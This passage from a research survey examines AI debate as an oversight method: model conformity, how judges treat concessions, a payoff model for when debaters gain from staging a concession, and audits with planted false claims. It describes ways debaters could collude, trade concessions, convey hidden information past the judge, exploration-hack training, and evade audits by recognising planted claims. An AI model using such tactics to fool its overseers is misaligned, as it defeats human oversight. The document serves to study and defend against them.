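Making models more stubborn also makes them less likely to accept corrections. Hussain and Nielbo tested six ways of making models resist wrong answers. The most effective earlier method helped models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers on MMLU, but they adopted 15.3 points fewer correct answers from others. Asking a model to work through the question before committing to an answer was the only method that improved both, by 7.2 and 9.6 points. It improved both only on MMLU, where the models could often derive the answer themselves,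 and not on the harder science questions or factual recall. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports a similar benefit, with step-by-step reasoning cutting conformity from 13.3% to 6.7%. But the agents in *Who Convinced Whom?* also wrote out their reasoning, so reasoning doesn't help if the model has effectively chosen its answer before it starts.

### Results on stronger models

Most of these results come from small or older models. Batra and colleagues used models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, and Wynn and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and two small open models. Hao and colleagues got their main results from GPT-4o. Newer models seem less likely to change their answers, at least on some kinds of question.

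Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, tested three GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling on 50 survey questions about political and social issues. In groups of two or three, the models ended discussions with the option they had first chosen in 92% to 97% of cases. Many exchanges involved little disagreement to begin with, but this seems to explain only part of the result. When Qian secretly instructed one model to argue against the other's conclusion, the other changed its option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction.

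What the models said was much easier to change. They reported strong agreement with the other model's message in 71% to 96% of replies when prompted to be friendly, and in 10% to 19% when prompted to be hostile. A model can agree with a message without giving up its own answer, so most of these replies weren't concessions. When a model strongly agreed with a message that had challenged it, it always changed its option in groups made up entirely of GPT-5.6 models. In groups that mixed models from different developers, it did so in 55% of cases, although there were only 20 such cases. The survey questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the changes were justified.

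Wang and Koch tested models including GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max on moral dilemmas. The more capable models could resist a majority but gave in when the opposition was unanimous. Qwen-3.7-Max also answered a small set of factual questions, and arguments for the wrong answer never changed its answers. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports no clear relationship between capability and conformity in simulated social situations. DeepSeek V4 Pro conformed 79% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini, the least capable model in the comparison, conformed 64% of the time.

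The kind of question may explain part of the disagreement. Hussain and Nielbo found that models with higher accuracy on MMLU gave in less often, while size made no difference. If stronger models hold out mainly because they can check more answers, this advantage should shrink on questions near the limit of their ability and on questions with no answer to check. None of the models in these discussions had been trained to win, so the advantage might also change when a model has a side to defend, as in an oversight debate.

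## Debate rules that forbid or permit concession, and how judges respond

In most experiments on debate as an oversight method, the rules forbid either side to concede. Carro and colleagues told their debaters in every round, "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement." Some newer methods let a model change sides, and one ends the exchange as soon as the two sides agree. Researchers can observe how a judge responds to a concession only with methods like these.

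### Why experimenters ban concessions

Irving and colleagues did not need to ban concessions in their original debate proposal, because a debater trained only to win has no reason to concede. Many later experiments prompt existing models to debate without training them to win. Carro and colleagues did this with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and worried that models trained to be truthful would drift towards a shared position and express it in different words. So besides banning concessions, they made each debater argue from an assigned view of the whole topic. In a debate about 1970s American policy on supersonic aircraft, for example, one debater had to argue as if such aircraft had never existed.

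The ban also makes an objector's refusal to concede uninformative, because the objector holds out whether the claim is true or false. Without a ban, an honest objector's refusal is evidence against the claim, as in the earlier worked example. But a judge has to know about the ban to disregard the refusal. The prompt for AI judges in the study named the statement each debater was arguing for but didn't mention that neither could give it up, so an AI judge could have taken a refusal to concede as a sign that the debater believed its statement.

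### Judges who never see a surrender

Debate under this rule made people more accurate in experiments with 507 human participants, about half of whom started with a false general belief about their topic. Consultancy made people more confident but didn't improve their accuracy.

The most confident people were right more often after a debate. In the pooled data from two of the experiments, 61.3% of all participants judged correctly after a debate, compared with 75.0% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. The scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, so a rating of 85 doesn't quite mean that someone expected to be right 85% of the time. If participants did mean it that way, the most confident were overconfident even though no debater had conceded.

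Results were also mixed for AI judges other than GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no significant change, but the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the stronger judges had little to gain because they already had most of the factual knowledge, while the smallest ones couldn't evaluate the arguments.

Every debate in the study ended with both sides still defending their answers, so the results don't show how a judge would respond to a concession. People may have benefited from the debates because each side kept answering the other until the last round. After a concession, a judge might keep weighing the arguments or might simply adopt the winner's answer.

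The AI judges did concede to one another. In some conditions, panels of three or seven judges discussed the debate before giving a final verdict, and any judge could switch sides. The researchers had assigned each judge a true or false belief about the topic beforehand. This table shows how often judges in the minority gave in to the majority.

| Panel | Gave in when the majority was right | Gave in when the majority was wrong | Ratio |
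|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 17.7% | 25.8% | 0.7 |
| Seven copies of one model | 8.6% | 16.5% | 0.5 |
| Three judges, mixed models | 25.8% | 18.7% | 1.4 |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 27.8% | 11.1% | 2.5 |

The last column divides the first rate by the second, so it is a rough likelihood ratio. In panels of identical models, a ratio below 1 means a concession was slight evidence against the majority's view. The difference between identical and mixed panels was statistically significant only with seven judges. The mixed panels also gave each judge a different demographic profile, so the improvement may not have come from the mix of models alone.

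In panels of three identical judges, 53.8% of minority judges switched when the panel had to reach a consensus, compared with 25.1% when they were free to disagree. Under the consensus rule, discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

### Persuasive style in debates with fixed sides

Debaters who are forbidden to concede can still influence a judge in other ways. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested four rhetorical manipulations on 369 people. In each debate, two AIs argued about a detective story, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each participant read one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

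The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to anchor the judge on earlier information, include logical fallacies, use technical jargon or add length. They did this sometimes for the correct side and sometimes for the incorrect one, which let them separate a speech's influence on the judge from its correctness.

On average, the manipulations shifted verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the full difference, since people chose a side about 17 points more often when it used a manipulation than when its opponent did. The estimates for single manipulations ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant alone.

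Two features of the design probably made the effect larger. Liu and colleagues first tested the debates on six language models, and kept a manipulated version only if it moved at least one model toward the manipulated side and none away. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out a fallacy or objected to the padding. The same tactics might work less well against a live opponent.

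The four manipulations did not include concession, so the 8.6 points can't be used to estimate its effect. A staged concession does share the second feature, though, because the opponent doesn't mention the other side's faults.

After giving their verdict, only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side, and only 11% identified the type of manipulation. Those who identified the side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, but people who had already rejected a side may also have been quicker to call it biased.

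Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. However, they used only four stories, and in each story the same side always went first, so differences between the stories could also explain it.

### A critic that chooses its side once

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a rule between banning concession and letting debaters switch sides freely. One model, the proposer, solved a coding or logic problem and argued for its solution. Another, the critic, chose at the start whether to agree or disagree and had to keep to that choice. Both could win or lose, so the critic didn't need to invent objections to a correct solution. A critic that agrees resembles an objector that has conceded, but it never claims to have held the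 opposite view.

In three of the five pairings of debaters and judges, judges separated correct solutions from incorrect ones better when they also heard the critic than when they heard the proposer alone. The gain was 7 to 16 points on a score that weights the two classes equally. Judges who heard the critic scored within 3 points of the critic itself. They mostly adopted its judgment, including its mistakes, and its most common mistake was to endorse a wrong solution.

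In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors and didn't help. Elasky and colleagues also looked for signs that a judge had checked the solution itself. A much smaller share of correct verdicts showed such signs when the judge could read a critique, as the table shows.

| Judge | Checked the solution, no critic | Checked the solution, with a critic |
|---|---|---|
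| gpt-oss-20B | 67% to 82% | 16% to 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% to 67% | 25% to 53% |

Each range covers a version with opening statements only and a version with rebuttals. These judges treated the critic's opinion as testimony to summarise instead of a claim to check. In the three successful pairings, judges checked at least 78% of the time in every version. A concession might discourage checking even more than an opinion does, because it suggests that someone has already checked, but Elasky and colleagues didn't test this.

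### How Disagreement Resolution works

In Disagreement Resolution, Jiang and colleagues removed the ban entirely and gave both advisers the goal of finding the correct answer. The procedure has five steps:

1. Two advisers answer a multiple-choice question separately. If they disagree, the exchange begins.
2. Each adviser reads the other's latest answer and reasoning, lists every point of conflict and says who has the stronger argument on it. The aim is to find the crux, the disputed premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
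3. Both advisers then decide, at the same time, whether to keep their own answer or adopt the other's. They restate their reasons and rate their confidence as low, medium or high.
4. If the answers now match, the exchange stops. Otherwise the advisers return to step 2, for up to five turns.
5. The judge chooses the final answer.

Formally, the judge receives the whole transcript. The published prompt includes each adviser's latest answer and reasoning, the number of turns used and whether the advisers agree, but not which adviser changed its answer. Under this prompt, the judge must confirm that any shared reasoning is sound and may override the consensus.

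A number puzzle shows how much timing can matter. The advisers had to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once, and identify the correct intermediate result. The solution is (3 + 3/7) × 7, so the answer is 3/7. Claude Sonnet 4 started with 3/7 and GPT-4o with 6. In the first turn each adopted the other's answer, and Claude dismissed its own correct method as too complicated. In the second turn they swapped back. In the third, GPT-4o switched to 3/7 again, while Claude kept 3/7 because it had noticed that GPT-4o's method, 3 × 7 + 3, used only three of the four numbers.

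The advisers ended up agreeing on the right answer partly by luck. If GPT-4o had kept its answer of 6 in the first turn while Claude switched to it, the exchange would have stopped with both agreeing on the wrong answer.

### Three endings and a formula

When exactly one adviser starts out right, the exchange can end in a truth consensus, with both advisers right, or in an agreement trap, with both wrong. If they still disagree after five turns, Jiang and colleagues call the result a disagreement collapse. The judge's accuracy is then approximately

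(1 − a) × P(truth consensus) + (1 − d) × q × P(disagreement collapse).

Here a is the probability that the judge rejects an agreed answer, and d is the probability that it chooses neither answer when the advisers are split. When it does choose between the two, q is its average chance of picking the right one. Agreement traps don't appear in the formula because a judge that accepts a wrong consensus is also wrong, so they add almost nothing to accuracy.

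In an ordinary debate with fixed sides, every exchange ends in disagreement, so accuracy depends almost entirely on q. Jiang and colleagues assume that q falls to one half for a judge with no ability. If the advisers nearly always agree, accuracy depends on how often they agree on the truth, and the judge's ability hardly matters.

### Accuracy with and without concessions

Jiang and colleagues tested the procedure on 620 questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, three collections of expert-level problems. They kept only questions on which the two advisers disagreed and one was right. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B served as judges. The table shows average accuracy over both judges and all three collections.

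| Advisers | Judge alone | Debate | Two independent advisers | Disagreement Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 52.2% | 59.3% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 46.3% | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| Overall | 19.6% | 49.2% | 57.0% | 62.1% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question collection, and 8 of those differences were statistically significant. Debate did better in the other two, both with GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, but not significantly.

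Disagreement Resolution compares less favourably with independent advisers, which each wrote five turns of argument without seeing the other's. With GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, independent arguments worked slightly better on average than letting the two talk, and much better on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-4o-mini was right 58.0% of the time after reading independent arguments and 38.6% after Disagreement Resolution. Disagreement Resolution's overall advantage over independent advisers comes entirely from GLM and Kimi.

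Always following the stronger adviser in each pair would have given an average accuracy of 64.6%, a little above Disagreement Resolution, but a judge wouldn't know in advance which adviser was stronger. To check that the results didn't just reflect one adviser's strength, Jiang and colleagues removed questions until each adviser's initial answers were right about half the time. Accuracy on this balanced set averaged about 59% with Disagreement Resolution and 42% with debate. The advisers therefore moved towards the truth overall.

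On Humanity's Last Exam, concessions between GPT-4o and Claude more often led to the wrong answer. In the balanced set, accuracy after Disagreement Resolution was only 34% to 36%, depending on the judge. The two advisers almost always reached agreement, and the judge almost always accepted it, so agreements on the wrong answer (agreement traps) must have outnumbered agreements on the right one (truth consensuses) by nearly two to one. A judge would have done better to choose the answer that the advisers had abandoned, though only about 64 questions remained in that set.

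The benefit of permitting concessions also depends on the judge. Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge for the GPT-4o and Claude pair, then ranked the three by how well they performed alone on each collection. Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the other two. Continued disagreement may give a stronger judge useful information that consensus would remove.

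### Near-total reliance on agreement

GPT-4o-mini accepted the advisers' consensus in 605 of 607 cases, but more than a third of the answers it accepted were wrong. The published percentages imply that it was right on roughly 390 of 619 completed questions, or about 63%. Only 14 of those questions ended in a disagreement or an override, so between 215 and 229 of the 605 accepted answers must have been wrong.

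This is close to total reliance, but it doesn't prove over-trust. The judge alone would have been right on about 19% of these questions, so following the advisers more than tripled its accuracy. A judge could also give each consensus only a 63% chance of being right and still accept every one, because no other answer would be more likely. To detect over-trust, the researchers would have needed a confidence rating from the judge, which the response format didn't include.

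The result is still worrying for oversight because the judge provided almost no protection against a shared error, whatever its confidence. Although instructed to confirm that the shared reasoning was sound, it rejected a consensus only twice and accepted more than 200 wrong ones. It had little ability to check the answers to these questions, so accepting may often have been the best it could do.

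### How much a switch was worth as evidence

The judge's response would make more sense if advisers conceded mainly when they were wrong. Jiang and colleagues report how often each model kept or changed its answer when it was right and when it was wrong. The table, calculated from these figures, shows how much more often each model switched when it was wrong than when it was right. The final column shows how confident a judge who started at 50% should be after one switch.

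| Model | Switched when wrong | Switched when right | Ratio | Justified confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 86% | 1.0 | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% | 1.1 | 52% |
| GLM-4.6 | 69% | 59% | 1.2 | 54% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 27% | 1.8 | 64% |

GPT-4o gave up its answer in about six of every seven turns, whether the answer was right or wrong, so its switches were worthless as evidence. Kimi K2's switches were the most informative, mainly because it more often kept a right answer.

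These ratios are calculated from pooled turns and do not measure how informative a final concession was. Long exchanges contribute more turns than short ones, and when a model switches back and forth, each switch is counted. The questions were also ones on which strong models disagreed, so the same models might concede more sensibly on easier ones.

A concession ends the exchange only if one adviser switches and the other keeps its answer, and keeping an answer can also be evidence that it is right. Kimi kept its answer in 73% of turns when it was right and 52% when it was wrong. If the two advisers' decisions in a turn were independent, the ratio would be about 1.6 when GLM switches and Kimi doesn't, and about 2.3 when Kimi switches and GLM doesn't. For GPT-4o and Claude, it would be only about 1.1 in either direction. This helps explain why GLM and Kimi did better under a rule that lets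 advisers agree.

The advisers' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether a switch was right. Jiang and colleagues scored each kind of action by comparing confidence with correctness, counting high confidence as 75%, medium as 50% and low as 25%. They describe the advisers as well calibrated when they chose right answers and poorly calibrated when they chose wrong ones. A simpler explanation that also fits the scores is that the advisers were about equally confident either way. If they never reported low confidence, GLM reported high confidence in about 97% of its switches to a right answer and 96% of its switches to a wrong one. The figures would be 85% and 81% for Kimi, and 65% and 52% for Claude, which had the largest gap.

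### The case for cooperation

Jiang and colleagues argue that debate gives models the wrong goal, because a debater wins by persuading the judge, and a weak judge can't always tell a good argument from a clever one. Advisers with a shared goal can settle some disagreements themselves, or reduce a long dispute to one point that the judge can check. The accuracy results give this argument some support, especially for weak judges.

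Their theoretical support is weaker. They prove that permitting concessions helps weak judges if the advisers are well calibrated, using a lower bound of 1 − 8β on the chance that both advisers end up right. A small β is supposed to mean good calibration, but their definition compares an adviser's belief with the answer it chose, not with the truth. An adviser that is 90% sure of a wrong answer, and gives that answer, gets an almost perfect score. In the experiments they compared confidence with correctness instead, which makes more sense. But the bound is positive only if β is below 0.125, and averaging their figures over all turns gives 0.24 to 0.27 for the four advisers.

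Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, also favour cooperation but warn against making agreement the goal. They distinguish between debaters who compete to win, those who seek consensus and those who try to add true information. The last group, the collaborative debaters, can accept a correct point from the other side without giving up their own answer, so the judge still sees disagreement that a rush to consensus would have hidden.

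They compared the three approaches on finding errors in answers written by GPT-4, using a score that weights catching errors more heavily than avoiding false alarms. In tests repeated ten times with four pairs of models, collaborative debate beat competitive debate by 12 to 37 points. It beat consensus-seeking debate by only 0.6 to 2.6 points, so losing disagreements to consensus lowered the score only slightly on average. Consensus-seeking debaters still settled contested cases largely regardless of which side was right, much as GPT-4o did in Disagreement Resolution. In some pairs, the stronger model abandoned a correct judgment to agree with a weaker partner.

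Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that collaboration can't do worse than competition, but they assume the least helpful stable outcome for competing debaters and the most helpful one for collaborating debaters. They also define collaborating debaters as ones that aim to inform the judge, and an overseer who could count on that aim would have much less need for a debate.

### When an adviser is dishonest

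Jiang and colleagues openly make a similar assumption in their evaluation, that advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They write that debate and Disagreement Resolution are "similarly vulnerable" if a model is fundamentally dishonest. They also warn that agreement traps could lead people to rely too much on a false consensus, and call for safeguards against errors on which models collude.

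They did test milder changes to the advisers' behaviour. In one condition, they told an adviser to make its partner feel validated and ready to agree, and in another, to put correctness before agreement. Accuracy on GPQA stayed between 66.7% and 68.3%, almost the same as without these instructions. But neither instruction required an adviser to defend an answer it knew to be wrong.

A debate that allows switching may be more vulnerable to a single dishonest adviser than one with fixed sides, because a liar can win by holding out until the honest adviser concedes. With fixed sides, the honest adviser defends the right answer to the end. At the pooled rates in the table, and if each turn were independent, the probability of abandoning a right answer at some point in five turns would be about 79% for Kimi K2 and about 95% for Claude Sonnet 4. These figures are only illustrative, since real advisers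 might become firmer after holding out once. When an honest adviser did concede, the concession would be sincere, and a judge that accepted almost every consensus would accept the wrong answer.

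## When two debaters gain from staging a concession

To stage a concession, one of the two debaters must deliberately lose a debate it might have won, whereas a dishonest adviser can win just by outlasting an honest one. The usual reason to expect debaters not to do this is that the game Irving and colleagues proposed is zero-sum, so one side can gain only what the other loses. A debater that ignores a flaw in its opponent's argument gives its opponent the win and gets nothing in return.

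Irving and colleagues applied the same reasoning to debaters that remember earlier debates. The two debaters' scores still add up to zero over any number of debates, so they cannot both score higher by trading favours than by competing honestly.

They also described two ways the game could stop being zero-sum. One is to reward both debaters when both seem honest. Nobody can define honesty in advance, so the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies and both collect the reward. The other is a security failure, where a capable debater hacks the debate software so that both sides always win. Its opponent could win by exposing the attempt, but would also win by keeping quiet.

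### A small payoff model

The zero-sum argument covers only the scores, but a debater might also care about what happens after the verdict. A simple model illustrates how strong that interest would have to be for both debaters to gain from staging a concession. Its numbers don't come from any experiment.

Suppose a debater argues against claim X. It gets +1 if the judge rejects X and −1 if the judge accepts it. Separately, it values acceptance of X at w, for some reason outside the game. If the judge accepts X with probability p, the debater's expected payoff is

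(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1 + w) = 1 + (w − 2)p.

If conceding raises the probability of acceptance from q to r, the debater's net gain is

(w − 2)(r − q).

Since r is greater than q, the gain is positive only if w exceeds 2, the difference between the payoffs for winning and losing. Suppose a concession raises the probability of acceptance from 50% to 90%. A debater with no outside interest (w = 0) loses 0.8 points by conceding, while one with w = 3 gains 0.4.

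A more gullible judge makes r − q larger, which increases the gain or loss but doesn't change the threshold of 2. If nothing the debater says can affect the verdict, r equals q and the debater loses nothing by giving up. Irving and colleagues let a debater resign when it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind.

### Paying debaters to concede

Like Jiang and colleagues, an overseer may want debaters to concede when they are wrong. Suppose the overseer therefore pays a bonus b for conceding gracefully. The debater now gains from conceding if

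(w − 2)(r − q) + b > 0,

which is the same as w > 2 − b/(r − q). The table shows how large w must be for different bonuses, first in a debate that the debater has almost lost and then in an open one.

| Bonus b | Acceptance rises from 94% to 98% | Acceptance rises from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | More than 2 | More than 2 |
| 0.1 | No outside interest needed | More than 1.75 |
| 0.4 | No outside interest needed | More than 1 |
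| 1 | No outside interest needed | No outside interest needed |

With a small bonus for conceding, a debater will drop a hopeless case, as the overseer wants. But the overseer can't tell honest concessions from staged ones and rewards both, so any bonus also makes staging more attractive. With a bonus of 0.4, a debater needs only half as much outside interest to throw an open debate. With a bonus of 1, it would throw the debate for the bonus alone.

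Removing the bonus doesn't make concessions trustworthy. Without it, a debater with no outside interest never concedes a debate it could still affect, while a debater with w above 2 concedes whether X is true or false. If w is unrelated to the truth of X, those concessions have a likelihood ratio of 1. With a small bonus, a debater concedes when it expects to lose. This should happen more often when X is true, so the concession gives the judge some information about how the rest of the debate would have gone.

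### Where the outside interest could come from

Two copies of one model might share an interest in the verdict. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same trained network for both debaters, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. Copies don't necessarily cooperate, since two copies of a chess program will each play to win. But if the model has a goal beyond the debate, both copies have it. If that goal is to get a particular piece of software released, for example, both want the judge to accept the claim that the software is safe.

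In an intermediate case, a debater cares about its copy's score as much as its own. Acceptance of X raises the copy's score from −1 to +1, which adds exactly 2 to w. The debater then neither gains nor loses by conceding, so even a tiny bonus or a slight preference for X would make conceding the better choice.

Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activity from earlier turns, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover. This would help debaters that really oppose each other, but it would also give cooperating debaters a channel that the judge can't read.

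Debaters might also gain by trading concessions across debates. If they care only about their scores, a trade gains them nothing, because each loses 0.8 points in one open debate and wins back 0.8 in the other. But if each also values winning one of the two debates at an extra 1 point, and they value different ones, both come out 0.4 points ahead when each concedes the debate that matters more to the other. Neither has an outside interest close to 2, so a trade can make a concession worthwhile when it wouldn't be on its own. The debater that concedes first must expect repayment, which is difficult if neither remembers earlier debates. Debaters that are copies of each other might manage to trade by predicting each other's choices.

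An operator who controls both sides can stage a concession even if neither debater gains from it. Yuu conceded on a command from Sasaki and Inaba's software, and no scoring rule could have prevented that. In oversight, the people who run the debate usually want a correct verdict, so they have little reason to script a concession, though they might if they planned to show the transcript to a customer or a regulator.

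Even an outside interest too weak to produce a concession can influence a debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analysed a debater whose payoff is its score plus a second objective multiplied by a weight much like w. This debater still tries to win, but among the arguments that would win, it chooses those that also serve its second objective.

One mathematical example uses a debate in which one side reports a long series of probabilities and the other can challenge any of them. The judge can only estimate the true values by sampling, so small biases in the reports go unpunished. The reporting debater uses these biases to convey information about a question the judge never asked. Each bias reveals very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, with almost no effect on the debater's chance of winning. A judge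 who sees two debaters compete to the end therefore can't conclude that they were only trying to win.

### Would advanced systems collude?

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that sufficiently capable AI systems would find ways to cooperate even if people set them against each other. In his example, one AI designs microscopic machines and another checks the designs. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker with paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its design. If the checker can verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it gains more by approving a dangerous design than by exposing it. People can't join such a deal because they can't reason reliably about the code.

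Yudkowsky also gives a version without verified commitments. The designer hides the code for a third AI inside its design, and a sufficiently capable checker can see that this third AI would divide the universe between the designer and the checker.

These two systems have different goals, which shows that debaters can collude without being copies of each other or sharing a purpose. In the payoff model, half the universe corresponds to a w too large for any practical reward for winning to match. Smaller deals have the same structure whenever both debaters prefer some outcome outside the game to the result of honest competition.

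Paul Christiano, who helped propose AI debate, disagreed. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he expects the first advanced AI systems to be too messy to understand each other by reading code. They would have to judge one another by behaviour, as people do, which would make a secret commitment much harder to verify. He also argues that overseers don't need to rely on the systems' incentives, because training can select for debaters that raise compelling objections to each other's proposals. A debater that deliberately lost debates it could win would score badly, and training would change it, whatever value of w it started with.

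But Christiano also agrees with Yudkowsky that, above some level of capability, AI systems with many different motivations would perform well in training, because doing so preserves their influence. A debater with w above 2 could therefore compete hard while developers were training it and concede later, when a verdict mattered to it.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) tries to remove this opportunity. It outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained through debate is safe to use for AI research. The developer would keep running debates after deployment, have every answer and action evaluated, and regularly retrain the system under the original rewards. A finished research paper would have to pass several more debates before anyone used it. Repeated debates would catch some accidental errors, but they would add little protection against debaters that colluded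 in the same way each time.

The safety case also requires training to reach an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by switching policy. The main threat the sketch identifies is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying behaviour that training would reward. Two debaters could do this by never attacking a certain kind of false claim, which would leave training with no such attacks to reinforce. The sketch describes the lack of a reliable safeguard as a major gap. It also warns that an AI model standing in for the human judge might collude with the system being trained.

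### Two debaters or many critics

The engineer K. Eric Drexler has made the most detailed case that collusion between AI systems is not inevitable. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed organising advanced AI as many specialised services instead of a single agent. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay adapted from a section of that report, lists six conditions that affect collusion. The table applies them to a debate between two copies of one model.

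| Condition | Favours collusion | Hinders collusion | Two copies in a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Favours it |
| Effect of one defector | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless everyone joins | Hinders it |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Mixed: same history, opposed scores |
| Communication | Free | Restricted | Favours it, although the judge reads the messages |
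| Repetition | Repeated decisions with visible actions | Single decisions, little visibility | Depends on what the debaters remember |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Present | Absent | Favours it |

Drexler argues that designers can choose most of the conditions that hinder collusion, and often have practical reasons to do so. For instance, several different critics find more mistakes than one, and any of them might expose a deceptive answer. Adding critics gives little protection unless they differ from one another. With five critics that each had a 50% chance of colluding, all five would collude about 3% of the time if their choices were independent, but 50% of the time if they were copies that always made the same choice.

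Yudkowsky's argument also challenges this design, because he expects even twenty superintelligent systems with different goals to cooperate with each other and exclude humanity. Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether restricting information and communication can stop very capable systems from making such a deal. Nobody can test this directly because such systems don't exist yet.

The two views are closer, however, on a debate between two systems. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, the AI researcher davidad finds Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups. But he agrees with Yudkowsky about unconstrained two-player games such as debate, where he expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the systems become more superintelligent. Drexler's list partly supports this distinction, because a two-player debate lacks several of the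 protections his argument depends on, though a single honest debater can still ruin the plan.

The dispute also affects forecasts of how well debate will work. Engels and colleagues estimated the chance that oversight succeeds when the overseen system is 400 points stronger than the initial overseer on a general rating scale. On such a scale, a player 400 points weaker should win about one game in eleven. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and 9% to 14% for three other oversight games. Debate did well partly because judges improved with general capability, while stronger debaters were hardly any better at winning. Engels and colleagues expected the result for debaters because the two sides oppose each other. If advanced debaters cooperated, as the researchers warn they might, the 51.7% estimate would no longer apply.

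### Coordination without instructions

Experiments show that current AI systems can coordinate without being asked to. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which AI agents competed, negotiated or worked together. Seller agents sometimes drifted into keeping prices high without any explicit channel for arranging it. When agents competed for a limited supply of cheap computing time, two of them could end up moving each other forward in the queue while delaying everyone else, which resembles an exchange of favours between debaters.

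Telling agents to behave fairly or avoid collusion often didn't stop them from settling into these strategies when the strategies benefited them and nothing in the environment enforced the rule. An instruction not to collude would therefore be weak protection in a debate.

But these markets weren't zero-sum for the agents that coordinated. Two sellers can both profit from high prices because the buyers pay them, and two agents at the front of a queue both benefit while those behind them lose out. Debaters scored only on winning can't both gain, so the simulations don't show that they would cooperate. The simulations do suggest that AI agents can find ways to gain together when such ways exist, which makes a bonus for conceding or a common goal outside the debate more worrying.

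Without colluding, debaters that share a goal can also stop checking each other. Chen and colleagues examined debates in which both models sought consensus and found models repeating each other's arguments almost word for word instead of verifying them independently. The instructions had asked for agreement, so this wasn't unprompted coordination, but a judge could easily have mistaken the repetition for a second opinion.

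The available evidence from training with opposed rewards is more encouraging. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a solver against a critic, the critic won too often in early runs rather than going easy on the solver. Those models may have had no interest in the verdict beyond their rewards, or may not have been capable enough to act on one, so the result supports Christiano's argument only for systems of that kind.

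## Tests that can reveal a staged concession

An honest objector and one that planned to lose can write the same final message, so reading a single debate closely rarely shows whether its concession was staged. Learning later whether the winning claim was true doesn't settle the matter either. In the earlier worked example, where 10% of debates were staged, operators had arranged 100 of every 145 concessions to false claims (about 69%) and 100 of every 640 concessions to true ones (about 16%).

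To detect a staged concession, an investigator needs either many debates or some access to the debaters. A visitor to the heat pump website can do little more than paste the conversation into another AI model and ask for its opinion. An overseer who runs the debates can plant test questions, rerun exchanges and question the debaters separately. With access to the models' weights, the overseer can also examine their internal activity.

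### Planting false claims

In a known-answer audit, the overseer mixes claims known to be false in with ordinary ones and counts how often the objector concedes to them. The honest opponent in the worked example concedes to 5% of false claims, and staging 10% of debates raises this to 14.5%. The number of planted claims needed to tell the two rates apart is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

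where p₀ is the honest rate and p₁ the rate with staging. The value 1.645 limits the chance of accusing an honest objector to 5%, and 0.842 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting the staging. With p₀ = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.145, the result is 47.5, so the overseer needs 48 false claims. An honest objector would concede to two or three of them on average, and the staged debates would bring the number to about seven.

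The formula uses the normal approximation, which is rough for such small counts. If the overseer raises the alarm at five or more concessions out of 48, the exact risk of a false alarm is 9%. With 53 claims and an alarm at six or more concessions, the risk is just under 5% and the chance of detection is about 80%.

Rare staging is much harder to detect, as this table shows.

| Share of debates staged | Concessions to false claims | Planted claims needed |
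|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.95% | 3,445 |
| 5% | 9.75% | 164 |
| 10% | 14.5% | 48 |
| 20% | 24% | 15 |

These figures hold only if the debaters can't recognise the planted claims. If they recognise half of them and behave honestly on those, staging in 10% of ordinary debates will look like 5% in the audit, and the overseer will need 164 claims instead of 48. Debaters that recognise every planted claim will pass an audit of any size. Even an objector that concedes to none of 48 false claims could have a true rate of conceding to false claims as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

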